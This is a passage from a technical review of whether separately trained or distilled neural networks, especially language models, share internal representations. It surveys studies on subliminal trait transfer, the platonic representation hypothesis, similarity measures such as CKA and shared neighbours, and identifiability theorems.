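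Output matching alone cannot explain this, because the final states have 256 dimensions and a softmax over three outputs depends on only two independent log-ratios. Even a perfect match would determine at most a two-dimensional part of each final state, and only for images of noise. The student's weights for the ten digit outputs did not change, because they do not affect the loss.

The missing constraint comes from the shared starting weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting network into the teacher. To a first approximation, this changes the extra outputs by JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If a student starts from the same weights and takes a gradient step on the squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student's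 weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever inputs and outputs it trains on. Since Δ improved the teacher's digit recognition, moving along it tends to improve the student's too. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its J is different and the argument no longer applies.

The argument covers only the first step, so Kitkana and Arora measured what happened afterwards. On average, 78% of training steps moved the student in a direction that also reduced its error on digits, though the average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten digits. This student had the same starting weights as the original student and almost the same distillation loss on the three extra outputs.

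In language models, a shared starting point helps a student inherit its teacher's traits but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number lists from teachers that favoured an animal. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in their random starting weights, their pretraining data or both. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every comparison student did, and the median rise in that probability in those cases, in percentage points.

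| Teacher and student share | Pythia: successes | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: successes | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Only the random starting weights | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Only the pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "data" here means the order of the training texts, and for OLMo it means the collection they came from. Transfer was by far the strongest in the first row, which corresponds to the theory because the student starts from the weights the teacher had before it acquired its preference. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, which is not surprising, since pretraining changes the weights a lot. Some transfer occurred even between the two families, in 14% of runs.

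Some of the signal is in the outputs. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones matched only for frequency, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. In a second experiment, students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary text. Restricting the loss to the teacher's top few tokens could strengthen the transfer, while leaving out animal names greatly weakened it. On SUB, by contrast, the attribute seems to have depended on improbable labels.

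Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and reports that the effect disappears when the whole model is trained. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all its weights, and the digit experiment does not use LoRA.

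Sharing weights also gives two models the same coordinates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns to add a fixed vector to its internal states, which steers it towards the teacher's preference. To transfer such a vector between unrelated models, one would first have to convert it with the matrix A that relates their last layers. If two models have recently diverged from the same weights, A may be close to the identity, so that the same vector has a similar effect in both.

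In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four language models. Tsatsos then applied them to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from its larger R1 model, without refitting the probes or fitting a matrix to align the representations. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30° to 35°. Yet the chance that a probe scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, initially between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by at most 0.011. The comparison is between each student and its own earlier version, however, so the student already had the preserved direction before it learned from R1.

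## How similar separately trained models are

Separately trained language models all approximate the true distribution of text, but none learns from another's predictions the way a distilled student learns from its teacher's. According to the theory, their predictions can be similar even when their last layers don't match. Researchers have compared trained models directly, but mostly with measures other than the theory's, and often in layers other than the last.

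### From linear matches to shared neighbours

In 2020, Roeder and colleagues illustrated their theorem with two separately trained copies of a small word-prediction model, whose final states had width 2 and so could be plotted. After they transformed one model's states with a fitted matrix, the states closely matched the other model's. They also reported that linear matches improved with more data, larger networks and longer training. Two models from the later CIFAR-10 retrainings, also of width 2, matched much less closely, perhaps because competition between words leaves fewer equally good arrangements for text.

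Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score from the DistilGPT-2 comparison that ignores only rotations and uniform scaling. It showed a very weak trend toward convergence, even when they compared only image models or only text models. They then switched to shared nearest neighbours, a score that finds the k items nearest to each item in each model's representations and measures the share that appear in both lists. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also compares unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact similarity may not matter.

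Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when compared on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, but the score reached only 0.16. With k = 10, that means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, against about 0.1 by chance.

Two models' final states can share nearest neighbours without a close linear match, and vice versa. Suppose each context in the four-token example stood for a tight cluster of similar contexts. Every context's nearest neighbours would lie in its own cluster, and the swap would move two clusters without rearranging their members. The neighbour score would therefore be 1, while the mean canonical correlation would stay at about 0.5. Stretching the final states by diag(1, 10), a linear map, changed which states were neighbours without changing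 any prediction.

Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a caption and searched for the best-matching pair of layers, so they also did not compare final states. Using only the last token's vector gave no strong signal. This makes sense if that vector mainly serves to predict what follows the caption, which may have little to do with the picture. When they added a prompt ending in "This is an image of a", the last token's vector aligned with the vision models almost as well as the average had.

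Searching for the best pair of layers makes deep models look more similar, because the highest of many scores is high partly by chance. Greater width also inflates CKA. To correct for both, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the whole comparison many times with captions and images mismatched, and counted only the excess over these shuffled scores as similarity. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. SVCCA, the variant of canonical correlation that Roeder and colleagues recommend, also lost its upward trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

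Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the link between language ability and agreement weakens when the set of items grows from 1,024 towards a million. In a larger set, the ten nearest items lie closer together, so agreeing on them probably requires finer detail. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the criteria for alignment by strength and places neighbour overlap near the bottom, far below the convergence that Huh and colleagues claim. But these replies mostly concern images and text, so they do not show that two language models lack a linear match.

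### Sixteen language models on the same problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They then computed the CKA between the models' vectors at the last token of each problem.

The models were more alike on problems they failed. In the main group of 14 models, the average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same for two models with roughly 70 billion parameters. Pairs of models that gave different answers also had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must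 work in similar ways.

One proposed explanation for the general pattern is attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. In six models, attention was more spread out on harder problems, which could make the resulting vectors more generic. This evidence is correlational (0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value), so it does not establish the cause.

The high CKA values call for some caution because the hard group contained only 201 problems, while models of this size have more than a thousand dimensions. Two sets of independent noise spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.91 on 201 problems. Real vectors vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers this baseline by an unknown amount. The neighbour scores are more reliable, because chance would give only about 0.025. They were 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, so the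 models do seem more alike where they fail.

Usama and Chang report a result that matters more for the last layer. They divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that the models encode problems similarly but prepare their answers differently. However, another comparison in the same paper found a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop must depend heavily on how one groups the layers.

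Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict whether one model's answers were correct, then applied them to other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of a model's answers, depending on the problems selected. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share representations but not a way of reasoning. They infer this from their results on layers and probes, and did not compare the models' reasoning step by step.

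They also did not measure the distance between the models' next-token predictions. A difference in answers is a poor substitute, because if one model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and another reverses them, their top answers differ but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. The models have different vocabularies, so one would have to match up their tokens before calculating a KL divergence between their predictions.

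### How close states can give distant predictions

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured KL divergence between the same model's predictions in two contexts, rather than between different models. They used words with several meanings, such as "bank", and compared a word's vectors in two sentences at every layer of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. To get a prediction from an early or middle layer, they applied the model's output layer directly to that layer's vector, a technique called the logit lens.

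In GPT-2, the average cosine distance between a word's two vectors rose from 0.069 in early layers to 0.215 in middle layers, then fell to 0.167 in late ones. Over the same layers, the KL divergence rose from 2.08 to 10.70 to 16.45. The other two models showed a similar pattern, except that the distance in Qwen rose again in the final layer. The late vectors still carried the difference between the contexts. When the researchers replaced the word's late-layer vector in one sentence with its vector from the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the other sentence.

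The formula for the logits shows how this can happen. Between two contexts x₁ and x₂, the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities changes by

(f(x₁) − f(x₂)) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Anything the two final states have in common cancels. Suppose the final state is (10, 1) after "the river bank" and (10, −1) after "the savings bank". Their cosine distance is only 0.02, because the first coordinate dominates both. Suppose also that the unembedding vectors of "erodes" and "lends" are (0, 3) and (0, −3). The first coordinate then has no effect on the logits. "Erodes" has probability 0.998 after "the river bank" and 0.002 after "the savings bank", and the KL divergence between the two predictions is 5.97.

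A small enough Euclidean distance between final states guarantees a small KL divergence between their predictions, because the distance between their logits limits the KL divergence. The distance between the logits is at most the distance between the final states times the largest factor by which the unembedding matrix can stretch a vector. Cosine distance gives no such guarantee because it ignores the lengths of the final states and the unembedding vectors. Hidden vectors also tend to get longer from layer to layer, which alone can raise the KL divergence unless one normalises them before applying the output layer.

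The study is weaker evidence about how models resolve meaning. A GPT-style model computes a word's vector from that word and the ones before it. In some pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the clue comes too late to affect the vector for "pen". In others, such as "The bank of the river was muddy", the words before "bank" reveal little about its meaning, so its vectors may differ only because the two sentences begin differently. Scott and colleagues also kept only pairs whose predictions differed enough, which partly explains the high KL divergences, but not their growth through the layers.

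The table sets out what each study compared.

| Study | Comparison | Layers | Similarity measure | Distance between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues, word model | Two training runs | Last | Fit of a linear map | None shown |
| Huh and colleagues | Vision models with each other and with language models | Best-matching pair for language and vision | Shared neighbours | None |
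| Gröger and colleagues | Language models with image and video models | Best-matching pair | CKA, SVCCA, shared neighbours and others, calibrated | None |
| Usama and Chang | 16 language models | Early to late | CKA, shared neighbours | Only whether answers agreed |
| Scott and colleagues | Two contexts in one model | All | Cosine distance | KL divergence between contexts |

None of these studies tests whether language models with nearly equal predictions have linearly related last layers. The CIFAR-10 retrainings measured both the difference in predictions and the linear similarity of representations, but in image classifiers whose predictions were far apart. A direct test would train one language model from several random seeds and report, for each pair of models, the KL divergence, the logit distance and the canonical correlations of the final states.

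### Causes in the data

Low loss alone does not force two models' last layers to match, so any further similarity needs another explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers disagree about what representations would be converging to. One candidate is the process that generated the data. Reizinger and others argued for this in 2025, and Liu, Gong and colleagues developed a version for language models in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025).

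Liu and colleagues assume that hidden concepts c, such as a text's topic or sentiment, generate both the text x and the next token y, and that x and y are independent once c is known. Bayes' rule then gives p(y | x) = p(y | c) p(c | x) / p(c | x, y) for any possible c. Taking logarithms and averaging over the concepts with weights p(c | y) gives

log p(y | x) = Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x) + b(y) − Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x, y),

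where b(y) does not depend on the text. The first sum is linear in the numbers log p(c | x). If the last sum hardly differs between tokens, we can subtract the equation for a pivot token and solve for the final state, as in the identifiability proof. The result is

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the square brackets hold one entry for every combination of concept values. The final state is then approximately a linear summary of how probable each combination is, given the text.

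Liu and colleagues keep the last sum small by assuming that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens used in the proof, taken alone, barely change the concepts' probabilities. But the second assumption also shrinks the contribution of the concepts, because it depends on the same differences between tokens.

The theorem also assumes that the model predicts the true distribution exactly. The last layers of two such models would already match linearly under the diversity condition. The theorem adds a description of what the matching states contain, but it does not cover models whose predictions are only close to the true distribution. Liu and colleagues report supporting experiments on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families.

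Huh and colleagues derive a stronger result for contrastive models, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Under ideal conditions, the dot product f(a)·f(b) equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Because the same function f produces both representations, the data determine the dot products between all the representations, so the representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. This argument does not apply to a next-token model, which has separate functions f and g. The proof also requires every observation to preserve all the information about the underlying event, which captions and photographs do not.

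### A guarantee from low loss for frequent tokens

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, does derive a guarantee from a loss that is only nearly optimal. It concerns the unembedding vectors of one model. Let ε be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's predictions, D the squared distance between two tokens' unembedding vectors, and q the overall frequency of the rarer token. Let Γ be the squared Hellinger distance between the contexts in which the two tokens occur, which is 0 if they occur in the same contexts equally often and 1 if they never share a context. Then

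√(1 − exp(−b²D/8)) − √(ε/q) ≤ √Γ ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D/8)) + √(ε/q).

Two tokens therefore have nearby vectors if they occur in similar contexts and distant vectors if they don't. The theorem assumes the same softmax formula as the rest of the theory. It also assumes that the variance of the final states lies between b² and B² in every relevant direction, even when contexts that favour a particular token get more weight.

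The guarantee is vacuous for a pair of tokens once ε reaches q, because the error term is then at least 1 and √Γ never exceeds 1. At a KL divergence of 0.01, this excludes every token that makes up less than 1% of the text, while the average frequency in GPT-2's vocabulary is about 0.002%. The requirement is still milder than that of the bound based on a probability floor, because q averages over all contexts.

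Two models with nearly optimal loss must both reflect the same pattern of shared contexts, but this may not be enough for a linear match. In the four-token example, no two tokens share a context, so Γ is 1 for every pair. The theorem then requires only that all four vectors be far apart. The original and the swapped model both satisfy this, whichever vectors are opposite each other. Wang also points out that the distances and the constants b and B depend on the choice of coordinates, which can make the bounds less informative.

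In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the rank correlation between the groups' distances in the model and the differences between their contexts was 0.79.

### Causes in architecture and training

Some of the similarity between models exists before training. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Their measure of shared neighbours was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture and that training makes models less similar. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models start out different and converge on the same representation of the world. It leaves open whether better-trained models are more alike than worse-trained ones.

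Kapoor and colleagues point to early training dynamics, and the gradient of the loss suggests one reason the start of training might matter. A new model gives all k tokens a probability of about 1/k, so the first corrections to its logits depend almost entirely on the data. Two models with different random weights therefore begin with nearly the same corrections. But in context 1 of the four-token example, these corrections raise the logit of "tea" and lower the other three equally. They do not favour the original arrangement over the swapped one, so the random starting weights could determine which one a model learns.

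Robustness to errors in a network's weights is another proposed cause of similarity between separately trained models. Usama and Chang recount a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that representations and behaviour can vary independently in networks made only of linear layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe suggest that the two can't vary as independently in networks that must tolerate noise in their weights.

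In the toy model from the start, noise can narrow the choice of coordinates. If every entry of f(x) and g(y) has a small independent error with variance σ², the logit's error has a variance of about σ²(‖f(x)‖² + ‖g(y)‖²). For "mat", this is 10σ² in the original model and 19σ² in its doubled version. Noise is therefore a reason to avoid coordinates that stretch the last layer, but not to prefer one rotation over another. It also doesn't help distinguish the two four-token models, because their vectors have the same lengths and one model is a relabelled copy of the other.

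Gradient descent may also prefer some solutions to others with the same loss. Huh and colleagues suggest that deep networks favour simple solutions, more strongly as they get larger, that larger models are better at finding the best representation, and that models with more tasks have fewer solutions available. All three ideas predict their finding that vision models were more alike when they solved more tasks. The two ideas about size also predict that wider networks are more similar, as they were on synthetic data. In 2024, Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers that behaved differently despite equal test losses, which is better evidence that training matters beyond the loss.

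A preference for simple functions could determine how a network arranges its final states when the output layer allows several arrangements. The proof that models can have different representations despite a small KL divergence between their predictions lets f assign any final state to any context. But a real network has to compute the state from the text, and a simple function tends to give similar texts similar states. "Three plus four is" and "The capital of France is" end in the same word and both need a fact to complete them, so a network might more easily learn to place their states side by side, as in the original four-token model, than opposite each other, as in the swapped one. If the same arrangements are easy for different networks to learn, their last layers could match more closely than their predictions require.

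## Layers before the last

When two models make identical predictions, their last layers match because the output layer computes logits using only dot products. Earlier hidden states pass through nonlinear layers before they reach the output. We can therefore re-encode an earlier layer with any invertible function, linear or not, and the predictions stay the same as long as the later layers undo the change.

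### A change that later layers undo

Suppose a hidden layer of one model holds two numbers, (a, b), for each context. A second model is the same, except that this layer stores (a, b + |a|) and an extra layer then subtracts |a| from the second number. The rest of the network runs as before. The extra layer can do this exactly with the common activation function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

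| Context | Statement | Hidden state, original | Hidden state, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | true | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | false | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The two models make the same predictions in every context. In the original, the second coordinate separates the true statement from the two false ones. In the copy, the true statement's state lies halfway between the other two, so no linear probe can separate the true statement from the false ones. No linear map, even with a constant shift added, turns the copy's states into the original's, because it would keep the true statement's state halfway between the other two.

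The same trick would fail on the final state. The output layer cannot compute |a|, so the change would alter the logits.

The copy has one more layer than the original. A network with a fixed architecture might not be able to perform the extra step, so how much a hidden layer can vary without changing the predictions depends on which networks we allow.

### When predictions determine a property

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. It splits a network at some layer into a representation h and a head c, which computes the output from h(x). Two networks count as the same predictor if their outputs agree with probability 1 on inputs from the data distribution. Having the same loss isn't enough, since two networks can reach it while making different mistakes.

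The fiber of a predictor is the set of all pairs (h, c) in some admissible class that compute it. Predictions determine a property of h exactly when the property is the same for every pair in the fiber. The proof is short because this nearly restates what "determine" means. The criterion is useful mainly because it depends on the admissible class, which claims about representations often omit.

For example, we could allow only models of equal width that meet the diversity condition, and split them at the last layer. All the final states in a fiber are then linearly related, so predictions determine which concepts a linear probe can read. If we instead split the models at an earlier layer and allow any later layers, the fiber includes re-encodings like the one in the table, so predictions no longer determine what a linear probe can read.

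One can also move within a fiber by appending information to the hidden layer that the head does not use, much as an output layer can leave some directions of the final state unused. Sevetlidis did this with image classifiers. On the OfficeHome dataset, appending each picture's domain label raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the domain from 67% to 100% without changing any of the classifier's predictions. This result was guaranteed, because the probe only had to read the appended label.

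A second experiment is less artificial but does not hold the predictions fixed. Sevetlidis trained classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with water or land in the background, using five training methods with ten random seeds each. Average test accuracy was between 87.7% and 89.0% for every method. Two of the methods compress the hidden layer, and they reduced its effective rank (roughly the number of directions its states use) to about 2, compared with 36 after ordinary training. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background ranged from 54.5% to 63.1%, so the classifiers made different predictions. The experiment therefore shows how much representations can vary at similar average accuracy, which is a weaker result than variation within a fiber.

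A narrower admissible class can make a property identifiable again. Suppose every admissible head is injective, meaning it never gives two different hidden states the same output. Then if a network gives the same output for an input and its mirror image, its hidden states for the two must be equal. Without this restriction, one network might have equal hidden states for mirror images from an early layer on, while another with the same outputs might have different ones until the output.

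### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrast of this kind between two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs three numbers that specify the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Plotting a single neuron's activity at every pixel also gives a picture, which let the researchers see what each neuron computes.

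The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind the chosen pictures and occasionally added neurons. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull's colours by gradient descent. Its picture looks identical to the original.

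The hidden neurons look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers. Varying a single weight in the evolved network could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. The researchers call the trained network's kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation".

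The trained network could contain the same tidy features in rotated coordinates. To check this, the researchers plotted the directions along which the neurons' activity varied most and moved the weights in random directions, and the contrast between the two networks remained. These checks address linear changes of coordinates, so a nonlinear re-encoding could still hide some shared structure. But if the evolved network gives a pixel and its mirror image nearly the same hidden state and the trained network does not, the trained network's later layers must merge the two states, which an injective head could not do.

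Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning explains the difference, because the skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like skulls. Gradient descent may not be the main cause, since a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley found that the same type of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder's produced larger, more bloated networks when it had a Picbreeder image as a fixed target instead of a human choosing the images.

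The evidence is mostly visual and comes from a toy domain. It shows that networks people have trained or bred can produce equal outputs with very different internal organisation, but not that this is common in language models. The researchers' evidence about language models is behavioural. For instance, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, which might mean that it had learned one general method of adding or that it had covered more cases. The researchers leave open whether training a network on many skulls instead of one would lead it to represent their symmetry.

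### A guarantee when later layers preserve distances

The hidden layer has much less freedom if the layers after it hardly stretch or squeeze distances. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* proves a version of this for arbitrary layers. It calls a representation ε-nearly identifiable if, for any two models that minimise the expected loss, a simple transformation brings every hidden state of one model to within ε of the other's state for the same input. In the theorem, this transformation is rigid, meaning that it combines rotations, reflections and shifts.

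The word "nearly" applies only to the hidden states. The theorem requires both models to reach the lowest possible loss and assumes that this determines their outputs, so it does not address models whose predictions differ by a small KL divergence.

Let f(x) now stand for the hidden state and g for the decoder, meaning all the layers that turn this state into the output. Suppose g changes the distance between nearby states by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. If g is also smooth and injective and the hidden states fill a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents, then the representation is ε-nearly identifiable up to a rigid transformation, with

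ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ.

Here Δ is the largest distance between two hidden states, and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The proof starts from the equal outputs, g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). Since g′ is injective, we can undo it and get f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T applies g and then the inverse of g′. T changes short distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². In a convex region, the straight line between any two states stays inside, so adding up short steps along it extends this limit to long distances. No distance then changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä proved in 2001 that a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, which must be rigid.

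In the example with |a|, the re-encoding stretches some short distances by a factor of 1.62. Since (1 + L)² must be at least 1.62, at least one of the two decoders must stretch or squeeze some distances by 27% or more.

The bound is very demanding. The constant c is about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three. In three dimensions, ε is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, so the decoder could change short distances by at most 0.14%. The researchers note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but acknowledge that the condition is hard to test.

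The paper also applies the theorem to GPT-style models, but there are two problems. First, a model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible inputs, so its hidden states are separate points and cannot fill a convex region. Second, two such models can make the same predictions even if one's final states are a stretched version of the other's. If a hidden layer passes its states on unchanged, those states would be stretched too, even though L is 0, and no rigid transformation would undo the stretch. For GPT-style models in general, the argument therefore supports at most a nearly linear match. Final normalisation would rule out the stretch, but it also gives vectors that differ only in length the same final state, so the decoder would no longer be injective.

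### Tests on trained networks

The researchers first tested the theorem on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They trained pairs of autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, starting the two from different random points and compressing each image to two numbers. To control the distortion, they used an activation function that multiplies negative numbers by α and leaves positive ones unchanged. The decoder's distortion factor is then at most 1/α³, which is 64 when α is 0.25 and 1.4 when α is 0.9.

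As the measured distortion fell, the compressed states of each pair came closer to a rigid match, even though the reconstructions got worse. This supports the trend the theorem predicts but provides little evidence about the bound itself, which requires factors much closer to 1.

They then compared pairs of existing models. The table gives the average distance between matched states after the best transformation, as a share of the largest distance between any two states. The rigid transformations could also change the overall scale. Masked autoencoders are networks that reconstruct images with missing parts.

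| Models compared | Layer | Error after rigid map | Error after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two training runs | Last | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | Compressed | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | Compressed | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, two training runs | Last | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Only the experiment with masked autoencoders tests the new theorem on a layer before the last. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* describes the linear alignment of the Pythia models as "excellent", but their error of 0.131 is about three times that of the autoencoders. A linear map matched the Pythia models hardly better than a rigid one, but it cut the autoencoders' error by more than half. The theory suggests the opposite pattern, because the last layers of language models can differ by any linear map, while a rigid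 map should nearly suffice for the autoencoders. Part of the autoencoders' improvement may be overfitting, because the researchers fitted and evaluated the maps on the same data.

They also tried to align the models without using information about which states belonged to the same input. They used linear independent component analysis to find coordinates for each model separately, then matched the coordinates, allowing for differences in order and sign. This achieved 59% and 38% of the best rigid map's improvement over just reordering the original coordinates for the masked autoencoders, and 25% for Pythia.

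### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a GPT-style model gives different prompts different final states with probability 1 over its random starting weights. This property, injectivity, concerns a single model, though it is easy to mistake for a statement about how similar two models are. The proof assumes a finite number of gradient descent steps and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

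The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have zero probability of being in it. The first case is impossible because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different final states. The result still holds after gradient descent because a training step cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on such a thin set. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

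Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models. They found no two prompts with the same state among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The smallest distance between two states in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They then reconstructed prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small by finding, one position at a time, the token that reproduces the observed state. This exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long.

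Injectivity guarantees that the information is present, but not that a linear probe can recover it. Both models in the table of true and false statements give the three contexts different states, yet a linear probe works on only one of the models. Injectivity also means that a language model's final state almost always changes when the prompt does, even by an extra space, so a claim of invariance can only be approximate.

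The theorem concerns one model at a time. The original and swapped four-token models are both injective on their four contexts, but no matrix relates their final states. If two models are injective, some function maps one model's states to the other's, because each state identifies its prompt and the prompt determines the other model's state. Such a function exists even between a trained model and one with random weights, so its existence is not evidence that two models represent text in similar ways.
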